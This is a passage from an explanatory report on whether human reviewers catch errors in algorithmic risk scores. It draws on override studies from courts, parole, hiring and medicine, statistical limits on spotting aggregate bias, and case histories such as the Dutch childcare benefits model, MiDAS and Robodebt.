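The comparison also counts unnecessary cash bail and new violent crime as equally serious errors. A county that worries much more about violence might prefer the stricter tool.

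### Parole officers in Georgia

Assessing overrides is harder when the decision changes how people behave. *Striking a Balance* (Assamidanov and Powell, 2023) studied parole in Georgia, where an algorithm gives people leaving prison a score from 1 to 10 and recommends standard, high or specialised supervision. The main sample was 8,352 people with scores near the thresholds between levels. Officers followed the recommendation for about three-quarters of them, chose stricter supervision for 15 percent and chose more lenient supervision for 11 percent.

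Assamidanov and Powell estimated the effect of parole officers' overrides using what they describe as random assignment of officers. They found that stricter overrides reduced new arrests, while lenient ones had no significant effect. They suggest that officers noticed facts the algorithm missed, and that the lenient overrides saved money without reducing safety.

The first suggestion goes further than the evidence, because closer supervision might reduce arrests for almost anyone near the threshold. To show that officers chose well, a study would have to compare the people they chose with similar people picked at random for closer supervision. The problem with the second suggestion is that an effect too small or uncertain to be statistically significant could still be harmful. Powell also works for the Georgia agency whose officers made the decisions.

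### Hiring and medicine

In *Discretion in Hiring*, Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018) studied 15 firms that introduced a job test for low-skilled service workers. The test helped predict how long applicants would stay, but managers could make exceptions and hire applicants with lower scores ahead of those with higher ones. Among managers with similar applicants, those who made more exceptions hired people who left sooner. If managers had made exceptions because they had learned something useful about the applicants, the hires of those who made more should have been at least as good as other managers' hires. The study compares managers, not single decisions, so some individual exceptions may still have been wise.

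Angelova and colleagues cite two studies of doctors who departed from written guidelines. Like algorithms, these guidelines recommend a decision, but no model produces a score. Abaluck and colleagues found that measurable differences in how patients respond to treatment did not justify most departures from the guidelines for atrial fibrillation, and that many doctors chose no better than chance. Finkelstein and colleagues found that doctors and their close relatives follow medication guidelines less often than other people do. Doctors presumably want the best treatment for themselves and their families, so they may depart from a guideline because they know it doesn't fit, but they may also be overconfident.

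In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023) separated a doctor's private information from her ability to use a machine's prediction. They asked professional radiologists to assess chest X-rays with or without an AI's prediction, and with or without the patient's clinical history, which the AI did not use. The history improved the radiologists' assessments, but on average the AI's predictions did not.

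Agarwal and colleagues found that radiologists made two mistakes. They gave the AI's prediction too little weight compared with their own judgment, and they treated it as an independent second opinion even though they and the AI were looking at the same image. A shadow on the X-ray could mislead both, so their agreement is weak evidence that they are right. The researchers concluded that, unless radiologists could learn to avoid these mistakes, it would usually be better to give each case to either a radiologist or the AI than to have a radiologist use the AI's prediction.

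*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two was better by itself. The losses were concentrated in tasks that required a decision. The combination tended to beat both when people were better than the AI, but adding a person tended to make the results worse when the AI was better.

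This roughly matches the arithmetic at the start of this section. A person who is better than the model is more likely to recognise its mistakes, while a person who is worse has many correct outputs they could wrongly overrule. But many of the experiments used volunteers on artificial tasks, and all predate the current generation of AI systems. The child-protection evidence is also more encouraging, since call workers in Allegheny compensated for many scores that were too low.

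In a more recent review of research on courts, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) conclude that decision aids have had modest or no effect on pretrial and sentencing decisions. They also call for more research into how judges' own characteristics affect their response to the advice. The differences among the 62 bail judges suggest that this matters, because an average can combine a few people whose overrides help with many whose overrides do harm.

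### Race and age

Overrides can be unfair even when the recommendations are not. In *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score*, Albright (2019) found that Kentucky judges were more likely to override lenient bail recommendations for moderate-risk Black defendants than for similar white defendants.

A racial gap can also arise even if every judge treats Black and white defendants alike. Suppose one judge follows 70 percent of lenient recommendations and receives them for 90 white defendants and 10 Black ones. Another follows 40 percent and receives them for 10 white defendants and 90 Black ones. Across both judges, 67 percent of the white defendants receive lenient bail, compared with 43 percent of the Black defendants.

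Albright also found evidence of this in her separate study of Kentucky's recommendations. In the March 2024 draft, she reports that lenient recommendations widened the gap in lenient bail between Black and white defendants with identical risk scores, because some judges followed the recommendations more than others. This result deserves some caution because the abstract of the 2025 version omits it.

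Riley (2024), in *Overriding (In)justice*, cites further research in which judges' overrides more often favoured white defendants. But overrides do not always widen racial gaps. Angelova and colleagues estimated the gap in judges' release rates between white and non-white defendants who were equally likely to commit misconduct. About a third of the judges had a smaller gap than the algorithm, and the judges who made more accurate decisions tended to be fairer too. A judge who ignores irrelevant facts about a defendant will often ignore race too.

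The effect of a shocking case also differed by race. After a judge heard one, release rates fell by 10 points for non-white defendants and by less than 1 point for white defendants, a change too small to distinguish from zero. Judges made these overrides after hearing about other people's crimes, without new information about the defendants.

Stevenson and Doleac (2022), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, studied felony sentencing in Virginia. Judges gave longer sentences to people with higher risk scores and shorter sentences to those with lower scores, but the researchers found no robust evidence that this reduced reoffending. One reason was that judges were systematically lenient towards young defendants, who are the most likely to reoffend. Much of this leniency would count as error if the sentences were judged only by their effect on reoffending.

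### Aims the outcome leaves out

But the judges in Virginia may have known that young defendants were risky. Courts have long treated youth as a reason for a lighter sentence because they consider young people less to blame. Stevenson and Doleac warn that earlier studies may have exaggerated judges' errors by ignoring aims such as matching punishment to blame.

The main objection to research on overrides is that a study can measure only some of what a decision is meant to achieve. If a judge gives a lighter sentence because the defendant is 19, or a child welfare hotline worker closes a case to spare a frightened family a visit, a prediction of future arrests or child removals can't show that they were wrong.

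The objection is weaker for the 62 bail judges. The law in their city allowed them to consider a fact about the defendant only if it affected the risk of misconduct, and officials told them so explicitly. Angelova and colleagues also checked whether the judges might have been pursuing other aims:

- Judges might have cared more about violence than missed court dates. When the researchers weighted each kind of misconduct by its cost to society, 91 percent of judges still did worse than the algorithm.
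- They might have favoured certain defendants, such as the young. When the researchers compared only defendants of similar age, race, education or severity of charge, at least 74 percent still did worse in every group.
- They might have accepted more misconduct in exchange for racial fairness. But the less accurate judges tended to be less fair as well.

These checks can't rule out every other aim judges might have. A judge might release a riskier woman because she has three children at home and jail a safer man who lives alone. Many people would sympathise, though the law did not allow it. But such concerns could explain why nine in ten judges did worse than the algorithm only if they were common and favoured riskier people fairly consistently.

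The objection is much stronger for sentencing, because judges have several lawful aims. Angelova and colleagues accept that their method would be difficult to use for sentencing or for college admissions, where officials also pursue several goals.

Interviews with pretrial officers show that other aims can be hard to separate from disagreement about the facts. Riley interviewed 74 people who work in or around American pretrial systems, and found that officers changed scores or recommendations for moral, political and professional reasons. One question in Virginia's tool is whether a defendant works at least 20 hours a week. An officer told Riley that he didn't care whether a job came with tax forms, because he thought the question was meant to capture how people spend their time. A colleague who counts only formal employment would give a defendant with informal work a different score.

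The score does not show whether the officer was being lenient with poor defendants or understood the question better than his colleague did.

Even when an override serves a legitimate aim, it may be weak evidence that human discretion protects people from a faulty model. A judge who shortens a 19-year-old's sentence because of his age would have done so even if the defendant's risk score were perfectly accurate.

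## Can a person who sees one case at a time detect a harm that appears only in aggregate?

A reviewer whose overrides are usually right can still fail to correct a serious harm if no single case reveals it. For example, a benefits agency might use a model to flag claims for possible fraud. If the model flags 10 percent of innocent claimants in one group and 15 percent in another, innocent people in the second group are one and a half times as likely to be investigated.

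An analyst who suspects this can compare the two rates, but chance alone will produce some difference, so she needs enough people to tell a real gap from luck. Researchers usually combine the 5 percent standard for statistical significance with a second standard, called power: if the gap is as large as this one, the test should find it 80 percent of the time. The number of people she needs in each group is then roughly:

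*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two groups' rates of false flags, and 1.96 and 0.84 are the values that correspond to the two standards. For rates of 10 and 15 percent, this gives 7.84 × 0.2175 / 0.0025, or about 680 innocent people per group. For a smaller gap, such as 10 percent versus 12 percent, she would need about 3,800 per group.

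If the 680 innocent people in each group were divided among 50 caseworkers, each worker would see about 14 from each group. On average, the model would have wrongly flagged 1.4 of those in the first group and 2.0 of those in the second. Even if the workers knew exactly which flags were false, only about 27 of the 50 would see more false flags in the second group. By chance, about 12 would see more in the first, and about 11 would see the same number in both. If these were a month's cases, a worker would need about four years to see as many people as the analyst's sample contains.

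The workers don't know which flags were false, though. A claimant's file doesn't show whether she is innocent, and a worker who clears her may never find out whether that was right. If the agency sends workers only the flagged claims, they also never see the innocent people the model didn't flag, so they can't calculate what share of innocent people it flags.

### What good review leaves behind

Suppose skilled reviewers catch half the false flags in both groups. The share of innocent people who face an investigation falls from 10 to 5 percent in the first group and from 15 to 7.5 percent in the second. For every 1,000 innocent people in each group, the reviewers spare 50 in the first and 75 in the second. Both groups benefit, but innocent people in the second group are still one and a half times as likely to be investigated as those in the first.

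| Share of false flags that reviewers catch | Rate left in first group | Rate left in second group | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 15% | 1.5 |
| Half in both groups | 5% | 7.5% | 1.5 |
| Half in the first, two-thirds in the second | 5% | 5% | 1 |
| 60% in the first, 40% in the second | 4% | 9% | 2.25 |

To close the gap, reviewers would have to catch a larger share of the false flags in the second group, and they have no reason to look harder there unless somebody tells them about the disparity. They could also widen the gap unintentionally. If people in the first group more often have regular payslips, for example, reviewers will find them easier to clear.

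Good review also makes the remaining gap harder to find. An analyst who looks only at the agency's final decisions would need about 1,470 innocent people per group to detect the difference between 5 percent and 7.5 percent, more than twice as many as before. She would do better to use the model's original flags, if the agency has kept them.

### A health score that measured spending

The best-known example of such a harm comes from an American hospital. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, studied a commercial model that health systems use to choose patients for extra care, such as a dedicated team of nurses. By industry estimates, such tools cover roughly 200 million people in the United States each year. The hospital's software automatically identified patients for the programme if their risk score was above the 97th percentile. It referred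 those above the 55th percentile to their doctors, who received information about each patient and decided whether the programme would help.

The researchers had the scores and health records of 6,079 Black patients and 43,539 white patients, and compared patients with equal scores. If the score measured medical need equally well for everyone, Black and white patients with the same score should have been about equally ill. But at the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients 3.8. At any given score, Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia.

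The fault lay in the model's target, the cost of a patient's care, which its developers used as a stand-in for how much care the patient needed. Care for Black patients cost an average of $1,801 a year less than care for white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons, including the difficulty poorer patients have getting to a doctor, and distrust or discrimination when they do. A model that predicts costs accurately will therefore underestimate how ill Black patients are, even though it does not use race as an input.

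The model predicted costs accurately. At the median score, care for Black patients later cost $5,147 and care for white patients $4,995. An auditor who compared the predictions only with later costs would have found almost nothing wrong. Exposing the bias took tens of thousands of records, and someone also had to think of comparing the scores with patients' health.

The doctors had each patient's record and could depart from the score. To find out how much they corrected it, Obermeyer and colleagues compared the patients who enrolled with those other rules would have selected.

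| Rule for choosing the same number of patients | Share who are Black |
|---|---|
| Actual enrolment, including doctors' decisions | 19.2% |
| At random among patients with similar scores | 18.3% |
| Worst predicted health among patients with similar scores | 26.9% |
| Worst predicted health, ignoring the original score | 29.2% |

If doctors had enrolled patients based only on the score, about 18.3 percent of those enrolled would have been Black. If they had picked the sickest patients at each level of the score, the figure would have been 26.9 percent. The actual figure was 19.2 percent, about a tenth of the way from the first to the second. The researchers credit the doctors with correcting a small part of the bias, but by the researchers' own statistical test, the difference between 18.3 and 19.2 percent could easily be chance.

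The doctors were not responsible for all of this, because enrolment also depended on administrative matters such as where the patient's doctor worked and whether the patient had continuous insurance. But the result is striking because each doctor could see how ill her own patients were. She had to judge whether each patient would benefit, and many patients of both races probably would have. Nothing in the file showed that Black patients were, on average, sicker than white patients with the same score.

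Changing what the algorithm predicted reduced the disparity much more. The manufacturer repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. When it worked with the researchers on a version that predicted a combination of health and cost, the excess fell 84 percent, to 7,758.

### Equal liver scores

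The Model for End-Stage Liver Disease (MELD) uses blood tests to predict whether a patient will survive the next three months. The US transplant network has ranked patients waiting for a liver by this score since 2002. One of the tests measures creatinine, a waste product that muscles make and kidneys remove. Women usually have less muscle, so a woman with the same creatinine level as a man tends to have weaker kidneys. *Sex-based survival disparities persist in liver transplantation* (Di Napoli, Nydam and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which this difference caused the score to understate women's risk by up to 2.4 points.

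In a study of 95,211 Americans who joined the liver transplant waiting list between 2017 and 2024, men had about a 10 percent lower risk of dying within 180 days than women, after adjusting for MELD score, age and race.

No transplant doctor could be expected to notice this from her own patients. In the year before the network last revised the score, about 92.9 percent of women and 93.9 percent of men survived for 180 days. By the formula above, a doctor would need more than 10,000 patients of each sex to detect that gap reliably. When a woman with a score of 24 dies, her doctor has no particular reason to think her score should have been 26, since some patients with a score of 24 do die.

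The network tried to correct the problem in July 2023 with MELD 3.0, which gives every woman an additional 1.33 points and limits the effect of creatinine. In Di Napoli and colleagues' figures, the gap then shrank from about 0.95 to 0.51 percentage points, while survival fell for both sexes. They call the revision a failure because a gap remained, but even with a national registry, the margins of error are too wide to show whether it helped.

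The harm also varies between countries. *GEMA-Na and MELD 3.0 severity scores to address sex disparities*, a study of Spanish patients, found that women had a 57 percent higher risk than men of dying or becoming too ill for a transplant, and concluded that MELD 3.0 could correct the inequity. In Germany, *Systematic Sex-Based Inequity in the MELD Score-Based Allocation System for Liver Transplantation* found that women were less likely than men to get a liver, but that similar shares died or became unfit for a transplant within two years of joining the list (23.9 percent of women and 24.3 percent of men).

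The formula explains only part of the gap. Women are smaller on average, so a donor's liver is more often too large for them. Some patients also receive exception points, which raise their priority when the standard score doesn't reflect their need. *Exception points and body size contribute to gender disparity in liver transplantation* found that 23.1 percent of men and 15.6 percent of women on the US list received these points between 2007 and 2013. Di Napoli and colleagues point out that liver cancer, a common reason for exception points, occurs more often in men. Each exception may be justified for the man who receives it, but together the exceptions push women further down the list.

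### One model, the same mistakes

Caseworkers also make mistakes without a model, but their mistakes tend to vary from one caseworker to another. One may distrust claimants who miss appointments, while another distrusts self-employed claimants. A self-employed plumber who gets the second caseworker this year may get the first next year and do better.

Creel and Hellman (2021), in *The Algorithmic Leviathan*, point out that a single automated system can replace thousands of human deciders, each with their own criteria, some good, some bad and some arbitrary. In their view, one arbitrary decision does not necessarily wrong the person it misclassifies. They are more concerned that when many organisations use the same algorithm, or different algorithms built on the same data, the same person can be shut out repeatedly for no good reason. *Algorithmic Pluralism* (2023) notes that few organisations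 have the resources to build their own systems, which is partly why sharing is common.

Researchers call the result outcome homogenization: the same people get bad outcomes from every decision-maker. *Picking on the Same Person* (2022) measures it as the share of people whom every system fails, divided by the share expected if the systems failed independently. Suppose three employers each wrongly reject 20 percent of good applicants. If their mistakes are independent, all three will reject 0.8 percent of good applicants (0.2³). If they all follow the same model, all three will reject 20 percent, 25 times as many. Each employer's own error rate is 20 percent either way, so even an employer with perfect records of its own decisions would see no difference.

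*Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (Toups, Bommasani and colleagues, 2023) found overlapping errors even among systems from different companies. The study examined commercial software from 2020 to 2022 that recognised speech, facial expressions or the sentiment of a text. On one set of spoken commands, three systems had error rates of about 22, 26 and 47 percent. If their errors had been independent, all three would have failed on 2.7 percent of the recordings, but they all failed on 12.9 percent. The overlap was greater than independent errors would produce in all 11 datasets. Improving a single system helped less than it might seem, because on average only 10 percent of the cases it newly got right were ones that every other system had got wrong.

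People's errors overlap as well. Toups and colleagues also compared models that diagnose skin conditions with dermatologists, and the dermatologists' results were even more alike than the models'. Doctors learn from similar textbooks and patients, so replacing a shared model with human judgment would not necessarily make errors independent. But the models were more likely to all be correct or all be wrong on darker skin than on lighter skin, while the overlap among dermatologists did not depend on skin tone.

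More recent work on language models supports the same conclusion. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that these models tend to make similar errors, and warned that they could systematically screen out some job applicants. In *Monocultural Biases*, Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026) asked ten models from different companies to choose which of two fictional applicants to interview for each of a series of job vacancies. They tested each model before and after post-training, the stage in which developers teach a model to follow instructions and give useful answers. The share of applicants whom all ten models rejected rose from 5.6 percent before post-training to 17.3 percent after it. Among the post-trained models, this share ranged from 12.2 to 21.7 percent across groups defined by race, gender and age, mainly because the models were less favourable to older applicants.

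Some of this agreement was correct, because post-training also made the models better at matching applicants' skills to the job, so they agreed more often about weak candidates. The models were also fairly small, able to run on a single processor, and no recruiter reviewed their choices. The experiment therefore shows that models from ten companies can share a bias, but it doesn't measure how many real applicants would be rejected for every job because of it.

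### Does sharing a model exclude more people?

Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, doubt that firms cause such a harm by using the same hiring algorithm. If 100 people apply for 90 jobs, ten will be left without one however the firms rank them. Even if every firm uses the same ranking, rejection by one doesn't guarantee rejection by the next, because once the first firm has hired its favourite, the runner-up is at the top of the list. Using different algorithms would change who ends up without a job, but it's not clear that this would protect any particular race or gender.

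This argument is good where the number of places is fixed, as it roughly is for jobs and donor livers. It is much weaker where each decision depends on a threshold. A fraud model can flag any number of claimants, so nobody in Sam's county escapes an investigation because another family had a higher score. Hedden and Raghavan accept that a person has a better chance of passing at least one of several different algorithms if each has a fixed threshold. They object that, for jobs, this assumes there would be more vacancies. The number of people who can be cleared of fraud is not limited in this way.

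They also argue that discrimination may be easier to detect when everybody uses one algorithm, since its ranking directly determines the outcomes. An analyst can test one model on thousands of files, and correcting it corrects every later decision. If 50 caseworkers had 50 different sets of prejudices, she would have to examine each set. But this advantage only helps someone who can test the model, which a caseworker looking at one file can't do.

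A shared model can also do harm without any prejudice or defect. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) showed mathematically that when several organisations adopt the same algorithm, they lose the benefit of independent opinions, and the overall quality of their decisions can fall even if the algorithm is more accurate than the method each would have used alone.

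### People who don't come back

People whom a model wrongly flags sometimes alert a reviewer to the mistake, but people it wrongly passes over rarely do. An innocent claimant may appeal or bring a bank statement that clears her. An applicant who gets no interview doesn't know how the software ranked her, and the recruiter who never read her application can't find out that she would have been good at the job. The hospital's software did not refer patients below the 55th percentile, so their doctors had no prompt to consider them for the programme. The agency's data will usually have the same gap because of selective labels.

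Toups and colleagues note that a person whom one system fails can get a second doctor's opinion or switch banks, but these options don't help if every system fails her. She also has no success elsewhere to cite as evidence that the first decision was wrong. A recruiter who learns that five other firms rejected an applicant may even take this as confirmation that she is unsuitable, not knowing that all six firms use similar software.

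Even a reviewer who sees a whole list of results can misread it if they don't see the other results. In *A framing effect in the judgment of discrimination* (Hsee and Li, 2022), people's judgments of whether a decision-maker had discriminated depended on whether they saw the accepted or the rejected candidates. If 60 men and 40 women apply to a firm and it accepts half of each, someone who sees the 30 men and 20 women it accepted may suspect bias against women, while someone who sees the 30 men and 20 women it rejected may suspect bias against men. Hsee and Li found that people expect equal numbers in whichever list they see and overlook what they could infer about the other.

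### What front-line staff can see

Front-line staff don't always need to compare rates to detect a harm that appears in aggregate. The analyst needs 680 people per group because she is looking for a difference in outcomes without knowing its cause. A worker who finds the cause may need only one case. If she opens a file and sees that the software has counted four earlier reports as zero, she has found a fault that could affect thousands of families. Knowledge of the subject can also help. A doctor who knew that the hospital's score predicted costs, and that some of her sickest patients rarely saw a specialist, could have guessed what was wrong without any statistics. A kidney specialist could have worried about creatinine before anybody counted deaths on the waiting list.

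Workers can also notice patterns that don't appear in the statistics. An analyst can compare only the groups that the agency records. If the software keeps attaching strangers' debts to people whose surnames have several spellings, the error may not show up in a comparison by race or gender, but a caseworker who has corrected three such files this month may recognise the pattern. People can also easily spot some errors that several systems share. Toups and colleagues easily labelled the facial expressions that all three commercial systems got wrong.

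A worker can recognise a mistake in one file without realising that it is systemic. Allegheny's call workers compensated for many scores that were too low, apparently without discovering the glitch that caused them. Correcting a file helps one family, but to help others the worker has to report the mistake to somebody who can check whether it is happening elsewhere.

In principle, pooling also solves the problem of small numbers. Fifty workers who each see 14 innocent people per group have together seen about 700 per group, which is enough to detect the gap between 10 and 15 percent. But a meeting where workers share their impressions isn't enough for the agency to detect it.

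Detecting a harm that appears only in aggregate requires data on how cases turned out, including some that the model did not flag. It also requires every worker to record the original score, the decision, the reason for any override and the person's group in the same way. Obermeyer and colleagues could compare patients only because the hospital recorded their race and kept health records that could be linked to their scores.

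The agency also needs to count all the cases, not just the suspicious ones. Suppose workers catch and report half of the false flags. If the agency handles 680 innocent people from each group, workers will report 34 false flags in the first group and 51 in the second. But they would report the same numbers if the model treated both groups alike and the agency handled one and a half times as many innocent people from the second. The agency can distinguish these explanations only if it knows the total number of cases from each group. If several agencies use the same model, they also need to combine their records to find the people whom they have all wrongly turned away.

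Finally, the results have to reach someone with the authority to change the model. A supervisor without that authority can only tell workers to take more care with the second group. The workers would then have to catch two-thirds of that group's false flags instead of half, every month, to make up for a fault that the developers might be able to fix once.

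## What happened when faulty systems ran under human supervision, and who was held responsible?

Official inquiries, audits and lawsuits have examined several systems that harmed thousands of people even though officials or doctors were assigned to check the results. Five facts help explain why the checks failed: what the system computed, what the reviewer saw, how long she had to review it, what she could change, and who first showed that the errors formed a pattern.

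### The Dutch childcare-benefits scandal

Working parents in the Netherlands can claim an allowance towards childcare. The tax administration pays it in advance and recovers any excess later. For years it demanded entire allowances back over small mistakes, such as a missing signature or an unpaid part of the childcare bill, and treated many parents as fraudsters. Families fell deep into debt, and the government resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

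Dienst Toeslagen, the agency that handles the allowance, used a risk model from April 2013 to November 2019 to choose childcare and rent claims for manual checks. The finance ministry's letter to parliament, *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2021), describes the model. Every month the model gave each draft award a score from 0 to 1 for the risk that the claim contained mistakes. The average was 0.05, and over 90 percent of claims scored below 0.2. The agency held back the highest-scoring awards until an official had checked them, taking as many each month as its staff could handle.

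The officials knew neither the score nor the reason for the check. They compared the claim with the legal requirements, asked for documents if something looked wrong, and could then raise, cut or stop the allowance or leave it unchanged. Because they never saw the score, they can't have anchored on it. But the agency's system filed these checks under the heading "high risk", according to Ministerie van Financiën's *Analyse risicoclassificatiemodel Toeslagen*, so officials may have guessed that somebody had grounds for suspicion.

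Dienst Toeslagen's *Resultaten van het onderzoek naar de gevolgen van de handmatige behandeling* (2024) reports the agency's later study of how the checks affected people. The model had selected nearly 93,000 claims, and officials had cut or stopped the allowance in 60 to 70 percent of them. Many people may have lost money because of missing paperwork rather than because they had no right to it, so the high percentage is not good evidence that the model worked well. In a sample of 100 childcare claims that the model selected and officials stopped, 88 parents had not fully answered a letter asking for information. The law required the agency to send a reminder and wait before stopping the payment, but officials sent one to only 6 of the 88.

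Such decisions could also affect the model, because the agency retrained it on claims that officials had found correct or incorrect. If the agency lost a parent's payslips and an official then stopped her allowance, the agency could later retrain the model on her claim as an example of an incorrect one.

Officials seem to have been no harsher with claims the model selected than with claims that reached them in other ways. Dienst Toeslagen compared 1,200 of each. Among childcare claims, 29 percent of the people in each sample later won official recognition as victims of the scandal, excluding people the agency had sampled because they were already recognised. The comparison for rent claims was unsuitable, and nobody reassessed whether the original decisions were right. But the childcare figures suggest that much of the harm came from what happened after selection. Until the end of 2019 the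 agency applied the law so strictly that a small mistake could have large consequences, and a family could be worse off if an official checked its claim carefully enough to find one.

Officials had real discretion over one decision, whether to mark a person for "deviating treatment", which sent every later claim or change to a manual check. Their instructions did not specify when to do so. They marked 39 percent of the childcare claimants selected by the model and 31 percent of those selected in other ways. The mark seldom led to a new request for evidence, but by using it officials extended the suspicion of claimants instead of correcting it.

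Among childcare claimants selected by the model, 21 percent did not have Dutch nationality, compared with 4 percent of all recipients. For rent claims, the figures were 31 and 7 percent. The model used nationality directly, and not being Dutch raised a claimant's score until the agency removed nationality from the childcare model in 2018 and the rent model in 2019. These gaps don't measure how many people the model selected wrongly, because people with low incomes receive larger allowances, so a mistake in their claims put more money at risk. The ministry still accepted that it could not rule out bias.

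No official could have calculated these percentages from her own casework, because the sampled files contained no reference to nationality and she never saw the claims the model had not selected. The deputy national ombudsman questioned the nationality indicator in 2013 and, after hearing the agency's explanation, concluded that the rules were not discriminatory by design but could be in practice. The agency evaluated the model's technical performance and financial yield, but did not properly examine whom the model was selecting until late 2019, when it did so for an advisory committee. In July 2020 the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, the Dutch data-protection authority, found the use of nationality unlawful and discriminatory. Its chairman said the tax administration had misled his investigators several times, the trade publication Nextens reported.

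### MiDAS in Michigan

In October 2013 Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency introduced the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS. The software searched for discrepancies in the records of people who had received unemployment benefits. It then automatically sent out a questionnaire and determined whether the person had committed fraud, as the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan described in *Cahoo et al v. SAS Analytics Inc. et al* (2020). It could also seize tax refunds and part of a person's wages. MiDAS found fraud if a claimant did not return the questionnaire or chose certain multiple-choice answers, according to Justia's case summary of *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023). The penalty could be four times the disputed amount.

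In some cases, no official looked at the claim before the fraud finding. In others, the computer flagged the claim and passed it to an investigator. The state later reviewed both kinds of case and published the results in *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, 2017).

| How the agency reached the fraud finding | Findings reviewed | Share reversed |
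|---|---|---|
| Computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Computer, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

The better-known error rate of 93 percent comes from an earlier stage of the review. By then, the state had checked about 22,000 cases handled by computer alone and upheld the fraud finding in 1,462 (Michigan Public, 2017). Claimants could still owe money after a reversal. The agency said that in most reversed cases, people had received money they weren't entitled to but had not intended to defraud anyone.

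The table can't show whether investigators halved the errors, because it includes only the people they still found guilty. Suppose investigators received 100 flags of the same quality as the computer's own findings, 85 of them false. If they upheld all 15 true ones, they must have cleared 73 of the 85 false ones to end up with a reversal rate of 44 percent (12 false findings out of 27), which would make them excellent reviewers. But the same reversal rate would result if the agency had sent them stronger cases, of which only 44 percent were false, and they had cleared nobody.

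Many of the errors that investigators missed came from averaging wages. By May 2017, the state had reviewed 14,454 findings in which staff had some involvement and reversed 47.5 percent of them. In 72 percent of those reversals, the original finding rested on averaged wages, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). Employers reported wages by the quarter, and the agency had spread them evenly over the weeks. Suppose a woman earns $6,500 in the first half of a quarter, loses her job, and claims benefits for the rest. Spread over 13 weeks, her pay comes to $500 a week, so she appears to have been working while she claimed.

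Human involvement failed to correct this systemic error in thousands of cases. If the state had let the findings based on averaging stand, it would have reversed only about 13 percent. An investigator who followed the agency's practice would have reached the wrong answer, so more attention would not have helped much. The state reversed the finding whenever an employer did not supply weekly figures, so some of these claimants may have worked while claiming, but the agency had no proof that they had.

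People inside the agency noticed that something was wrong. Stephen Geskey, a lawyer who led its policy unit, testified that he had recommended against the decision trees that produced fraud findings, but his advice "went unheeded", as the judge recounts in *Cahoo v. FAST Enterprises LLC* (US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan). The director, Sharon Moffet-Massey, had the automatic fraud findings switched off around August 2015, after staff told her that the system was finding fraud too often. When most accusations are false, people can suspect a problem from fewer than 680 cases per group. Even so, the warning took effect only after 22 months. Lawyers for claimants had seen a sharp rise in appeals, and by April 2015 more than 26,000 cases were waiting for a judge, according to an audit covered by FOX 17 (2016).

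Michigan's legislature responded with a law that bars the agency from finding fraud without human verification (Associated Press, 2017). The law would have prevented the fraud findings made by computer alone, but it would not by itself have prevented the findings based on averaged wages, because people had already taken part in many of those.

### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme used the same kind of averaging with far less human checking. Australian benefits depend on a person's income each fortnight, but the tax office recorded income for the whole year. If the two did not match and the recipient could not produce old payslips, the software divided the year's income by 26. A student who earned A$13,000 during six months of work, and honestly claimed benefits for the other six, would seem to have earned A$500 every fortnight.

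Before the scheme began in 2015, officials looked into mismatches themselves and could ask an employer for payslips. They did about 20,000 reviews a year. By late 2016 the scheme was starting as many as 20,000 reviews a week, and recipients had to disprove the debts.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme described early warnings in its 2023 report. Government lawyers had advised in 2014 that this use of averaging did not fit the legislation. In 2017 Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, warned the head of her department in writing that the department was pursuing people for money they did not owe, but the averaging continued. That year Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard appeals, ruled against averaging in several cases. The government did not appeal, and his rulings stayed unpublished.

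The government conceded the point in November 2019, when Deanna Amato challenged her debt in the Federal Court with the help of Victoria Legal Aid. By then it had unlawfully claimed more than A$1.7 billion from about 433,000 people. The lawyers and Taylor had correctly identified the problem but had no authority to stop the scheme. Having officials review each file again would have helped only if they had been free to reject an averaged figure.

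### Cigna's bulk denials

American health insurers often employ doctors to decide whether a treatment was medically necessary. In March 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported on a system called PxDx at the insurer Cigna. The software checked each claim against a list of the tests and procedures that Cigna accepted for the patient's diagnosis. If the claim did not match, the software placed it in a batch for a company doctor to deny. According to internal records that ProPublica obtained, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A former Cigna doctor said that he and his colleagues signed off denials in groups without opening the patients' files.

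Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said that the software did simple matching to speed up payment for common, low-cost tests and procedures, and that patients had already received the treatment before the review. Matching codes may not require a doctor, but if a patient's doctor had an unusual reason for ordering a test, somebody would need to read the file, which takes longer than a second.

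Patients sued Cigna in federal court in California that July. In March 2025 the judge dismissed some of their claims and let others proceed, without deciding whether the allegations were true.

### A cancelled alert in Baltimore County

In October 2025 a camera system at Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, misidentified a student's crisp packet as a gun. The school district's safety staff reviewed the image and cancelled the alert. The principal had not seen the cancellation and reported the alert to the school's police officer, who called for support. Armed officers handcuffed and searched the student, 16-year-old Taki Allen, and found no weapon.

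Unlike in the other cases, human review caught the error, but the correction did not reach the principal in time. The district and Omnilert, which makes the system, both said the technology had worked as intended by sending an image for people to check. That is a fair description of the software, but the process as a whole failed to protect Allen.

### When was there discretion to fail?

| | Dutch risk model | MiDAS | Robodebt | Cigna's PxDx |
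|---|---|---|---|---|
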